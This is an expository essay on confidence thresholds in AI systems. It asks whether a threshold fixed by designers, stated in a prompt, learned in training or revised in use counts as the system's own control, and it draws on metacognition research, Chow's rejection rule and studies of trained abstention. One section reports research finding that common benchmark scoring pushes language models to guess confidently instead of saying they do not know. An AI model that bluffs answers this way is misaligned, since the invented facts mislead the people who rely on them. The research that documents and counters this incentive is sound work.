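# Whether a confidence threshold set by designers counts as a system's own control

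## Confidence, thresholds and the question of whose control it is

Many artificial intelligence systems estimate how likely their answers are to be right, and some use the estimate to decide what to do next. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, rated its confidence in its answers and used the rating to decide whether to press the buzzer, as the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming described in Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do something similar by either answering a question or replying that they do not know.

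A decision of this kind needs an estimate and a level that the estimate has to reach. Psychologists call the level a criterion, and engineers usually call it a threshold. An engineer may set it, a user may state it in an instruction, training may produce it without anyone writing it down, or the system may adjust it as it runs. If a system withholds an answer because its confidence fell below a number that its designers chose, it is not obvious whether the system is controlling itself or the designers are controlling it. The issue is ownership of control, meaning whatever relation makes a piece of control the system's own and not merely something done through it. One can ask whose control it is without first settling whether the system experiences anything.

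### Monitoring and control

The basic vocabulary comes from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognitive processes into two levels. The object-level carries out tasks such as learning a list of words or searching memory for a name. The meta-level contains a model of the object-level, a kind of running simulation. In monitoring, information flows from the object-level to the meta-level, which updates its model. In control, the meta-level changes the object-level by starting, continuing or ending an activity. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

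Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens call a mechanism with monitoring but no control "spylike", because it has information about the system but no means of affecting it. A mechanism with control but no monitoring sends commands but receives no information about their effects. Nelson and Narens treated monitoring as a logically independent component because commands themselves carry no information back.

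Their account of a student preparing for an exam already contains a threshold. Before starting, the student sets a "norm of study", which is the degree of mastery the expected test will require, raised somewhat to allow for forgetting. While studying, the student judges how well each item has been learned, and stops when the judgement reaches the norm. The student sets this norm, but bases it on a test that somebody else designed.

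Researchers who work on language models have adopted Nelson and Narens's terms, though they do not always apply both monitoring and control. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for example, uses the terminology but studies only monitoring. Thresholds belong to control, which good monitoring does not guarantee. A mechanism that only observed a system could make excellent estimates without influencing what the system does.

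### Confidence, calibration and resolution

Confidence is a system's internal estimate of the probability that its answer or decision is correct, a definition close to the one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). It differs from an estimate of how likely something is in the outside world. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, uses "confidence" only for belief in the success of one's own decisions and actions, and "certainty" for belief about other quantities, such as the orientation of a line.

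Researchers can derive a language model's confidence score from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or they can ask the model to state its confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these methods do not measure the same thing, and that models asked to state their confidence are mostly overconfident. A rule such as "answer if confidence exceeds 0.8" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which measure of confidence it uses.

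Confidence can be good or bad in two separate respects. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual proportion correct, so that a well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Resolution, which many authors call sensitivity or discrimination, is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Suppose that two programs each answer 100 questions and each get 70 right:

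- Program A has confidence 0.70 on every question. Its calibration is perfect and it has no resolution.
- Program B has confidence 0.95 on its 70 right answers and 0.85 on its 30 wrong ones. Its resolution is perfect and its calibration is poor.

If both programs answer only when confidence exceeds 0.8, A never answers, while B answers every question, including those it gets wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would eliminate B's errors. No threshold would help A, because any threshold would let through either all of its answers or none. Resolution therefore limits what a threshold can achieve, and calibration determines whether a particular threshold has the effect its value suggests.

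Human learners can recall far less than expected. Nelson and a colleague told students to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it on a coming test, but the students later recalled 49% of the items, according to Nelson and Narens. Either their confidence was badly calibrated or they stopped studying before they were sure, and the recall figure alone cannot show which.

Engineers can improve a model's calibration without changing its resolution. In a common method, temperature scaling, they divide the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, which keeps the ranking of answers by confidence the same. Kumaran and colleagues chose their constant using 1,000 questions kept apart from the main experiment. Scaling can still change what a system does. If each question had two possible answers, for example, halving Program B's raw scores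 would lower its 0.95 to about 0.81 and its 0.85 to about 0.70. An unchanged threshold of 0.8 would then let through all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Anyone asking who set the threshold therefore has reason to ask who chose the constant too.

### One program in four versions

A question-answering program might compute an answer and a confidence value. If the confidence exceeds 0.8, the program reports the answer. Otherwise it abstains by outputting "I don't know". The 0.8 threshold could have originated in at least four ways.

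The threshold could be designer-set, meaning that an engineer wrote it into the code as a constant, perhaps after working it out from how bad errors and abstentions are. A language model supplies an answer and a confidence, and ordinary software compares the confidence with, say, 0.8 and prints either the answer or "I don't know".

Designers could instead use an instructed threshold, which they state in the prompt by telling the model, for example, to answer only if it is more than 80% confident. The model then has to apply the rule itself, because no code compares its confidence with the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues gave models instructions of this form in one part of their experiment and varied the number.

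In another version, the program had a trained threshold, which nobody had set by hand. Training rewarded correct answers, penalised wrong ones and gave abstentions a score in between, and the program came to answer when its confidence was above 0.8 and abstain when it was below.

Finally, the program could store the threshold as a number, currently 0.8, and revise it. It would raise the threshold after a run of errors and lower it after a run of needless abstentions.

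Put the same questions to all four today and they will answer and abstain alike. An observer who saw only their behaviour could still estimate the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues do this by fitting a curve to a model's choices. Leaving out a term that they include for the difficulty of the question, the curve is

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and c is confidence. Answering and abstaining are equally likely when β₀ + β₁c equals zero, that is, when c = −β₀/β₁. That value is the implicit threshold. If the fit gave β₀ = 16 and β₁ = −20, for instance, the implicit threshold would be 0.8. The size of β₁ reflects how abruptly behaviour changes around that point. A line of code would produce a sudden step where a trained network might produce a gentler slope, but an engineer could imitate the slope by adding some randomness to the code. The method recovers the level at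 which behaviour tips over, and it would return the same 0.8 for a typed constant as for a number that emerged from training.

The versions respond differently when circumstances change. If wrong answers became twice as harmful, an engineer would have to edit the constant, and whoever writes the prompt would have to rewrite the sentence. The trained version would need more training, or a new instruction that overrode its trained behavior. The self-revising version might adjust its threshold without anyone's help, provided that the tally it keeps reflected the new harm. Even then, it would be following a designer's choice about how many errors should raise the threshold and by how much.

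### Why the origin might matter

These distinctions bear on an argument about machine self-awareness. Estimates of uncertainty are easy to produce. A neural network that sorts pictures into categories typically gives a probability for each category as part of its normal output. Kepecs and Mainen (2012), in *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals*, drew on work with rats to argue that elementary neural computations, available to a wide range of species, can generate confidence. Critics conclude that having such an estimate is not enough for self-awareness, because otherwise self-awareness would be nearly everywhere and the term would be trivial.

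A common reply is that the estimate must also affect what the system does. *AI Awareness* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle with a subsystem that supervises its operation and reports errors, and argues that such monitoring "remains passive and reactive" without agency or some self-reflective mechanism. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this reply requires control as well as monitoring, so it excludes the spylike mechanism.

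The critic can answer that the program with a 0.8 threshold in its code meets the requirement, because its confidence determines whether it answers, even though an engineer only had to write an "if" statement. If that is enough, a great deal of ordinary software meets it too.

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova raises a closely related objection to the definition of introspection in Kammerer and Frankish's *What forms could introspective systems take?* (2023). They say a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that makes the information available to guide its ongoing behaviour. Zakharova describes a smart heating system whose thermostats monitor every room, exchange readings and adjust the temperature, while a built-in assistant learns the household's habits. She argues that this system monitors and regulates itself but plainly does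 not introspect. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that a thermostat network has no mental states to represent. Zakharova replies that their definition does not require a system to represent its states *as* mental, so the mechanism could be the same in a case that counts as introspection and in one that does not.

The question-answering program is harder to dismiss than the heating system, which mainly measures room temperature. The program estimates the correctness of its own answer, which is much closer to what psychologists study as metacognition.

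Psychologists have a similar dispute about what counts as metacognition. The metacognition entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the objection that if unconscious predictive processes count, keeping one's balance should too. Defenders of the broader view answer that metacognition assesses the informational quality of activities such as remembering and problem-solving, and that it involves conscious feelings. The restriction to informational quality does not exclude the program, because estimating whether an answer is right is that kind of assessment. The appeal to feelings might exclude it, but only by making control depend on consciousness.

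Another option is to require that the control be the system's *own*. On this view, the engineer who set the threshold at 0.8 did the controlling in advance, and the program merely carries it out. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) makes a similar distinction about monitoring. It accepts that temperature scaling can improve a model's calibration, but argues that this "cannot constitute metacognitive change" because it leaves the model's parameters and inference mechanisms unchanged. Someone who accepts that reasoning might extend it to a threshold in the code around the model. Whether the extension works depends on what "own" means, and people may mean any of three things by it here.

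### Location, history and revision

"Own" may refer to location, in the sense that control is the system's own if it happens inside the system. Whether a constant in the surrounding code qualifies then depends on whether the system is the whole program or only the language model. A trained threshold is inside the system either way. If the threshold is given in a prompt, the number comes from outside but the comparison happens inside, so someone who cares about location has to decide which matters.

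Others count a piece of control as the system's own if the system's history produced it. The trained threshold meets this condition more easily than the constant or the prompt, although designers chose the rewards that shaped it. The self-revising program produced its current number from its own record of errors, but it did not produce the rule for revising. If an engineer measures the trained program's implicit threshold, finds 0.8, and types that figure into a second program that was never trained to abstain, both programs have the same threshold, but only the first learned it.

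In a more demanding sense, control is the system's own only if the system can recognise reasons for acting differently and change its threshold because of them, a capacity philosophers call reasons-responsiveness. A trained threshold that cannot change after training would fail this test, even if it is internal to the system and has a rich history. The self-revising program would pass only if adjusting a number after a run of errors counts as responding to a reason, rather than just reacting to an error count. The prompted version is hard to classify. A model that can follow an instruction to use 0.8 can presumably follow one to use 0.6, so its threshold is more flexible than the constant, but so far it has changed its threshold only when somebody told it to.

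## Thresholds written by engineers

The simplest of the four programs has the 0.8 threshold in its code, and ordinary software compares each confidence score with that constant to determine whether to print the answer. The comparison uses only these two numbers, so a score of 0.81 has the same effect as 0.99.

Engineers call this selective prediction, because the system makes predictions only on the inputs it selects. Some versions score uncertainty instead of confidence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) add a gate that releases a language model's answer only if its uncertainty is at or below a threshold. Similar rules govern cascades, in which a small model tries each query and passes the hard ones to a larger model. According to *Conformal Cascade* (2026), production cascades decide which queries to pass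 on by applying a threshold to a confidence signal.

### The best constant for a given penalty

An engineer who knows how bad errors are can calculate the constant. Suppose that a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −k and an abstention scores 0. If the probability that the answer is correct is p, the expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p(1 + k) > k, or

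p > k/(1 + k).

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, k is 1 and the program should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If an error does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to 0.91. The 0.8 in the example program corresponds to k = 4, so an engineer who typed it because it looked sensible has, in effect, treated one wrong answer as cancelling four right ones. If errors then became twice as harmful, k would be 8 and the engineer should raise the constant to about 0.89.

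Abstaining usually inconveniences the user, who has to look elsewhere for an answer. If each abstention scores −0.5, the program should answer when p exceeds (k − 0.5)/(1 + k), which lowers the threshold for k = 4 from 0.8 to 0.7.

Researchers who study classifiers call the same result Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Chow's classifier either assigns an input to a category or rejects it, leaving it unclassified. A correct classification carries no penalty, an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c. If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when 1 − p < c, or equivalently when p > 1 − c.

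We can convert the payoff schedule into Chow's costs by measuring how far each outcome falls short of a correct answer. An abstention falls short by 1 and an error by 1 + k. Dividing both by 1 + k gives an error cost of 1 and an abstention cost of c = 1/(1 + k). The threshold 1 − c is then k/(1 + k), as before.

| Penalty for an error (k) | Chow's cost of rejecting (c) | Answer if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
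| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule needs little information. With c at 0.2, a classifier only has to establish whether p is above 0.8, because it would make the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96. An estimate can therefore be quite inaccurate without affecting the decision, as long as it falls on the correct side of 0.8.

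The derivation treats p as the true probability of being correct, but the program has only its confidence, and an error in that confidence matters when it moves an answer across the threshold. Suppose an overconfident program assigns 85% confidence to a set of answers, but only 60% of them are correct. With k = 4 it will give those answers and score an average of 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1, when abstaining would have scored 0. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) adds that deep neural networks make the probabilities especially hard to estimate.

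The damage does have a limit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, proved that the accuracy of the answers a system accepts is at least

τ − ε/q,

where τ is the threshold, ε is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, and q is the fraction of inputs that the system accepts. With a threshold of 0.8 and an average gap of 0.05, a system that answers half of its questions will get at least 70% of those answers right. If it answers only a tenth of them, the guarantee falls to 30%, because the whole of the miscalibration might lie in that tenth.

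### Choosing the number from data

Engineers often lack a value for k, or do not trust the confidence scores enough to use the formula. They can instead run the system on questions with known answers and look for a threshold that gives acceptable results. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 for handing decisions from a small language model to a large one, using 2,100 scoring decisions that each model made in an educational assessment. It looked for the cheapest threshold that kept kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's own result. This procedure needs resolution but not calibration, so a threshold of 0.62 can mark a useful place in the ranking of decisions even if the small model is not right 62% of the time at that score.

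Other methods start from a target error rate. In Dong and Shinnou's procedure, the user specifies the highest acceptable proportion of errors among the answers that the system gives. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run the unchanged language model on a set of calibration questions, recording an uncertainty score for each answer and whether the answer was acceptable.
2. For each threshold on a list fixed in advance, count how many answers the system would have given and how many of those were wrong.
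3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold, since the observed rate may be low by luck.
4. Choose the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the bound at or below the target. If none qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

The choice of bound can decide whether a threshold passes. Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10%, and a single candidate threshold would have let through 200 answers, of which 10 (5%) were wrong. Dong and Shinnou offer two upper bounds on the true error rate. At 95% confidence, the simpler one is about 14%, so the candidate fails, but their exact binomial bound is about 8%, so it passes.

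Skipping this allowance for luck is risky because a threshold can pass its test through a lucky run in the calibration sample. As the threshold loosens, each extra correct answer improves the tally and each extra error worsens it. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to an earlier method that picks the loosest threshold that passes. The chosen threshold missed the error target even though the calibration questions and the later questions came from the same source.

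Zhang and colleagues leave an engineer even less to choose. Their cascade first calibrates a small model and a large one by temperature scaling, then uses the large model's accuracy on the calibration questions as the threshold. The small model answers alone if its confidence is at least that high, and otherwise the large model runs too. In one pairing, the large model scored 79% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 46% on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems. If its accuracy on the calibration questions was similar, the small model needed a confidence of about 0.79 to answer an MMLU question alone but only about 0.46 for a MathQA question, where the large model was less accurate. Across six language benchmarks, the method avoided about 47% of calls to the large model and improved accuracy by a relative 1.9% over using the large model alone. The method also combines the two models' outputs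 on some of the harder questions, so these results are not due to the threshold alone.

This rule is related to Chow's, with handing the question over in place of rejecting it, and the expected loss from handing over in place of c. Zhang and colleagues show that if the small model is calibrated, the best threshold is 1 minus that loss, which is the large model's error rate plus a penalty for running it. Without the penalty, the threshold is the large model's accuracy.

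It is hard to say who set the 0.79 threshold. Engineers wrote the rule that produced it, but no engineer chose the figure, and a better large model would raise it without anyone deciding to. If "learned" means that a procedure derived the value from examples, this threshold is learned, though the language models themselves learned nothing when the procedure set it. It also differs from a trained threshold because anyone can open the file and read or change it.

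It is therefore more useful to ask where each part of the choice came from than whether the threshold was set by hand or learned. In Dong and Shinnou's method, the user decides what error rate is too high, and the data determine how uncertain an answer can be before errors reach that rate. No amount of calibration data could supply the user's figure, just as none could supply k. Someone who thinks a threshold belongs to whoever decided how much errors matter will therefore attribute the fitted threshold to the user, even if the fitting was fully automatic.

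### When the data change

Fitted thresholds can work very reliably as long as conditions stay the same. In a test described in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), researchers repeatedly split a set of questions in half at random, chose a threshold on one half to produce a target abstention rate, and applied it to the other half. On average, the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target. The halves were similar because they came from the same set, but new users may differ from earlier ones. Dong and Shinnou's guarantee requires that the calibration and deployment data have the same distribution and that the model stay fixed.

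Suppose the example program receives 1,000 tax questions a week and answers 700 of them, getting 90% of those right. With k = 4, it scores 630 − 4 × 70 = 350. The government then rewrites the tax code. The model's confidence doesn't change, so the program still answers 700 questions, but now only 75% of its answers are right. Its weekly score falls to 525 − 4 × 175 = −175, and it would do better to abstain on every question.

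The comparison still lets through scores above 0.8, but those scores no longer reliably indicate correct answers. The program can't detect this because it gets no information about which answers were wrong. An engineer who watches only the number of abstentions will see the usual 300 a week. The problem will be discovered only if somebody checks answers against the new law or enough users complain. If the change had instead made the model less confident, abstentions would have risen and the engineer could have spotted the problem without checking any answers.

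Once engineers know about the change, they may be able to raise the threshold, but that will help only if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model is equally confident about the old rules and the new ones, giving it new information would help more than changing the threshold.

A system can also outgrow its threshold as it operates. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a simulated robot arm that either acts or requests help. At each step the robot retrieves recorded demonstrations that resemble the current scene, and a model proposes an action. A small additional network predicts how far the action will differ from an expert's. If the prediction is at or below a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise an expert supplies one. In the experiments the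 expert was another trained controller.

The user states an acceptable rate of task failure, and an algorithm finds the threshold. It runs the robot on calibration tasks at each candidate value, discards the values that fail a statistical test against the target, and keeps the remaining value that required the least help. The robot met its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task set. In the other, it succeeded on 78.9% of tasks against a target of 80%. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the requests mattered. With one of the models, a robot that requested help equally often but at random moments succeeded on 65.5% of tasks, compared with 72.0% for the robot that used the threshold.

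The expert's corrections then go into the robot's store of demonstrations. The model's parameters stay the same, but the robot may now retrieve different demonstrations for an identical scene and so produce a different action with a different predicted uncertainty. Liu and colleagues note that the old threshold may no longer keep failures below the target, so they refit it on new calibration tasks after every update. The refitting follows a schedule, for example after a fixed number of tasks, so nobody has to notice that the threshold has stopped working. The robot cannot refit the threshold alone, because it needs new calibration tasks and a record of which attempts failed.

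A rigid rule can be as good as a flexible one, or better. The philosopher Joëlle Proust (2006), in *Rationality and metacognition in non-human animals*, gives the example of sea snails that move up and down with the tide by summing the intensity of light and gravity. The snails do well because food is plentiful and predators are few. Flexible control takes more resources to maintain and introduces its own errors, and in her account it becomes worthwhile when the environment changes enough to threaten a rigid system. The tax program's environment has changed that much, but its engineers would have to adapt the program because it can't adapt itself.

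This differs from the model that Proust later proposed for animals that decline difficult tests. As Langland-Hassan explains it in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, one mechanism gathers evidence for each option until the evidence reaches a threshold, and another mechanism in the same animal adjusts the threshold according to earlier successes and failures. In Liu and colleagues' robot, the closest equivalent of the adjusting mechanism is a calibration procedure that runs between periods of use.

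### Where the system ends

In the tax program, the comparison happens in a wrapper, meaning ordinary software around the language model. An engineer could instead build the comparison into the neural network by adding a final unit that switches on when confidence exceeds 0.8, with the 0.8 stored among the network's parameters. The enlarged network would behave exactly as the wrapped model did. Anyone who says that the enlarged network controls itself but the wrapped model does not must accept that moving one line of code can change whether the control is the system's own.

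Proust's work suggests a way to draw the line without relying on location. In metacognition as she describes it, commands and feedback are internally related. The system issues each command in response to feedback on an earlier one. She does not require the system to represent its own mental states. A simple mechanism that links certain cues to the chance of success can be enough, so an "if" statement is not ruled out just because it is simple. But on her account, a self-regulating system must have the intrinsic function of affecting itself. Devices merely joined in a loop do not meet this condition, even if each one affects the next.

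Such a condition might rule out Zakharova's smart heating system, whose thermostats are devices joined in a loop. Some engineers require less. In *Robot Metacognition*, Anil Meera, Collis and colleagues (2025) argue that adding a "confidence block" to a robot's decision-making scheme would give the robot metacognitive abilities. For Proust, adding the block could not settle whether the robot has them, because a designer can join two devices without creating anything that has the function of regulating itself.

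The wrapped language model seems to fail her test. The model's function is to produce text, and it would produce the same text if nobody calculated a confidence score. The wrapper's function is to affect something other than itself, namely what happens to the model's answers. The two hardly form a loop, because an abstention changes nothing in the model before the next question. The robot comes closer, because its requests for help bring in corrections that change its later actions and uncertainty.

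The parts of a wrapped system may also be easy to exchange. In Zhang and colleagues' cascade, the threshold depends on the large model's accuracy, so an engineer can replace the small model and fit a new temperature for the replacement without changing the threshold. The threshold therefore looks more like part of the setup around the small model than part of the model itself.

A defender of the program can reply that this examines the wrong system. The program made up of the model and the wrapper abstains, even though neither part does. Engineers built that program to withhold its own weak answers, so it does have the function of affecting itself. Similarly, a monkey can regulate itself even if no single part of its brain regulates itself. The "extended mind" hypothesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers is a precedent. Its central idea, as Proust summarises it in *Adaptive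 Control Loops as an Intermediate Mind-Brain Reduction Basis*, is that a mind continuously coupled to its environment is not contained in the skull. By the same reasoning, a system can presumably include more than a file of model parameters.

The reply is right that "the system" need not mean the language model, but it is then hard to say where the system ends. If the wrapper belongs to the system because the program could not abstain without it, the engineer who updates the threshold may belong too, because without the engineer the program could not go on abstaining at the right times. The larger system of program and engineer does control itself, but this shows only that engineers can control programs, which was not in dispute.

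One way to stop earlier is to include only parts that fit one another specifically. Liu and colleagues trained their uncertainty network on one model's internal representations, and it would probably be useless with another model. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes robot planners whose threshold for requesting help also depends on the model in use. By this standard, a threshold fitted to one model's scores is more plausibly part of a single system than a value of 0.8 that an engineer could paste into any program. However, the standard makes unity a matter of degree, and close fit alone does not show that the whole has a function of its own.

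The result therefore depends mostly on what "intrinsic" means. If it excludes every function that comes from a designer's intentions, the wrapped program fails the condition, but so does the network with the comparison built in, so the wrapper is not the reason for the failure. If a designer can give a system an intrinsic function, the wrapped program has a reasonable claim to one, since its engineers designed the whole to withhold its own answers. For the network to pass and the wrapped program to fail, functions would need some other source, such as learning, that had shaped the network but not the program. Moving the 0.8 threshold from the wrapper into the network does not provide such a source, because the engineer still put it there.

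## Thresholds shaped by training rewards or adjusted in use

An engineer who moves a 0.8 confidence threshold from the wrapper into the network has still chosen the threshold. But training can also produce a network that answers above about 0.8 and abstains below it, without anyone choosing or even knowing that figure. The designers then choose the training examples, the rewards, or a rule that adjusts the threshold while the system runs.

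### Learning to reject and to defer

Some researchers build the reject option into training instead of adding it afterwards. *Classification with a Reject Option Using a Hinge Loss* (2008), by Peter Bartlett and Marten Wegkamp, is one example. In one common design, the model outputs an answer and a score, r, and the program releases the answer only when r is above zero. Training adjusts both outputs to reduce the total penalty, using Chow's values of 1 for each wrong answer released and c for each rejection.

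Suppose that c is 0.2 and that the training data include 100 questions about treaty dates, of which the model gets 70 right, and 100 about capital cities, of which it gets 85 right. Releasing all the treaty answers gives a loss of 30 and rejecting them gives a loss of 20, so training pushes r below zero for those questions. Releasing the capital-city answers gives a loss of 15 and rejecting them gives a loss of 20, so r ends up above zero. If the second output can distinguish finer kinds of question, the same comparison applies to each kind, and the program learns to answer when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c, or 0.8. This is Chow's rule again, but the finished program contains no 0.8 and only compares r with zero, which is not a level of confidence.

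The second output may not measure confidence. The program could learn from the wording alone that it often gets treaty questions wrong, much as a student might skip every question on a topic after failing a mock exam. It would then abstain at suitable times without estimating how well it had handled the particular question.

In learning to defer, the rejected questions go to someone else, such as a human expert or a larger model, and the training data show how well that expert does. If the model is right with probability p, the expert is right with probability e, and a handover costs h, the ideal rule is to answer when

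p > e − h.

Zhang and colleagues' cascade used a single figure for the large model's accuracy on a given set of questions. A learned gate can in effect use a different figure for each kind of question. If handovers carry no penalty and the expert is right on 95% of contract questions but only 60% of tax questions, the cut-offs are 0.95 and 0.60, so the system has no single threshold. The engineers set the penalties for errors and handovers and chose whose record to train on, but nobody decided that the system should answer tax questions at lower confidence.

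Language models can learn to reject questions by imitation. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of R-Tuning as a baseline. They sampled 256 responses to each training question. If none was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know", and they trained the model to reproduce the data. The labelling rule contains a written threshold, though the trained model does not. A question that the model got right once in 256 attempts kept its answer, so a model that imitated the labels perfectly would attempt many questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

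### Payoffs in place of a number

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a scoring procedure assigns each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. Designers who want the model to abstain when it is unsure can set the reward at +1 for a right answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". An engineer would compute a threshold of k/(1 + k) from these rewards, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gives the same formula for a learner. A learner that knows its chance of being right and maximizes its expected reward will arrive at the same threshold. With k = 4, it will answer when that chance is above 0.8 and abstain when it is below.

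The designer has chosen an error penalty of 4 instead of a threshold of 0.8, and each number determines the other. Anyone who credits a written threshold to the engineer because the engineer decided how bad errors are has the same reason to credit this one to the designer. But the designer is less certain to get a threshold of 0.8 this way than by writing it directly, because a payoff of −4 produces that threshold only if training works as the ideal case assumes.

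### Scoring that rewards guessing

Designers can also set a threshold without meaning to. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which amounts to k = 0 and a cut-off of zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that under such grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has about one chance in 365 of scoring, while it would have no chance if it admitted ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

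They then argue that the scoring shapes the models, because developers tune and compare models by their results on these tests. A model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, so developers are pushed towards models that guess, even if every developer would prefer honesty. If they are right, many models have a trained threshold near zero that nobody chose, although people did choose the scoring that led to it.

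They propose stating a confidence target, t, in each test question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. This reverses the engineer's formula by choosing the threshold first and calculating the penalty from it. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the paper misprints it as 2) and 0.9 gives 9.

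Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real-world harm an error causes, but say this harm varies too much between applications for a general test to capture. A stated confidence target can be somewhat arbitrary and still allow objective grading. Stating the target also lets a single model score best at every target. If the penalty is hidden, whether a bold or a cautious model scores best depends on the penalty.

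In 2026, Nature published a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which uses different payoffs. As Moon (2026) describes them in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Answering earns p on average, so it still beats abstaining when p exceeds t. Many payoff schedules produce the same threshold, so an observer who measured a threshold of 0.8 could not tell which one had produced it.

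### What models learn from such payoffs

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of the scoring directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer factual questions using retrieved documents, with two rewards. One gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including abstention. The other was the same except that abstention scored 0.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
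|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstention scored as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention scored 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

When abstaining earned no more reward than an error, the model almost stopped abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies. The three-way reward halved the share of wrong answers but lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points.

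They also varied the payoff for abstaining while keeping the payoffs for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1. Abstention payoffs of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 correspond to ideal cut-offs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions respectively. Abstention rose with the payoff, as it should, but the rate cannot show how close the model came to each cut-off.

Mohamadi and colleagues changed the penalty instead. They trained six copies of a small model on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, with k set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. The copy with k = 0 almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With k between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. In a larger model trained on school competition mathematics, increasing k from 0 to 10 cut wrong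 answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%.

The puzzle model with k = 20 abstained on everything, which an ideal learner would not have done. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the k = 10 model under the harsher k = 20 payoffs, it earned 0.559 per puzzle, whereas constant abstention earns 0. The same kind of model was therefore capable of a better policy, but training with k = 20 did not produce one. The k = 10 model had also come close to abstaining on everything. About 80 steps into training it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it abstained on 10%.

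*KARL* (2026) explains how training can get stuck in this way. Many training methods sample several responses to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions score above average and are reinforced. Once the model abstains in every response, all the rewards are equal, and it can no longer learn which questions it could have answered. *KARL* reports this collapse with the plain payoffs of +1, 0 and −1.

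The engineer's formula assumes that the chance of being right is known. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) points out that a learner must find out from data both what to answer and where to abstain. At a threshold of t, an error falls short of a perfect score by 1/(1 − t) times as much as an abstention does, which is 5 times at a threshold of 0.8 and 20 times at 0.95. At high thresholds, a model that has not yet learned the answers can avoid the largest losses by abstaining. The threshold it ends up with may therefore depend on the order in which it learned things, as well as on the rewards.

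### A penalty that cancels out

A model trained under one reward scheme learns one level of caution, so researchers have tried to train a single model to follow whatever target the user states. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, drew a random threshold t for each training question, put Kalai and colleagues' instruction in the prompt and rewarded the model accordingly. The model's refusal rate hardly depended on t, and it refused too often even when t was 0. Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with a single model, which abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the whole range of penalties, compared with 34 for models trained separately on each penalty.

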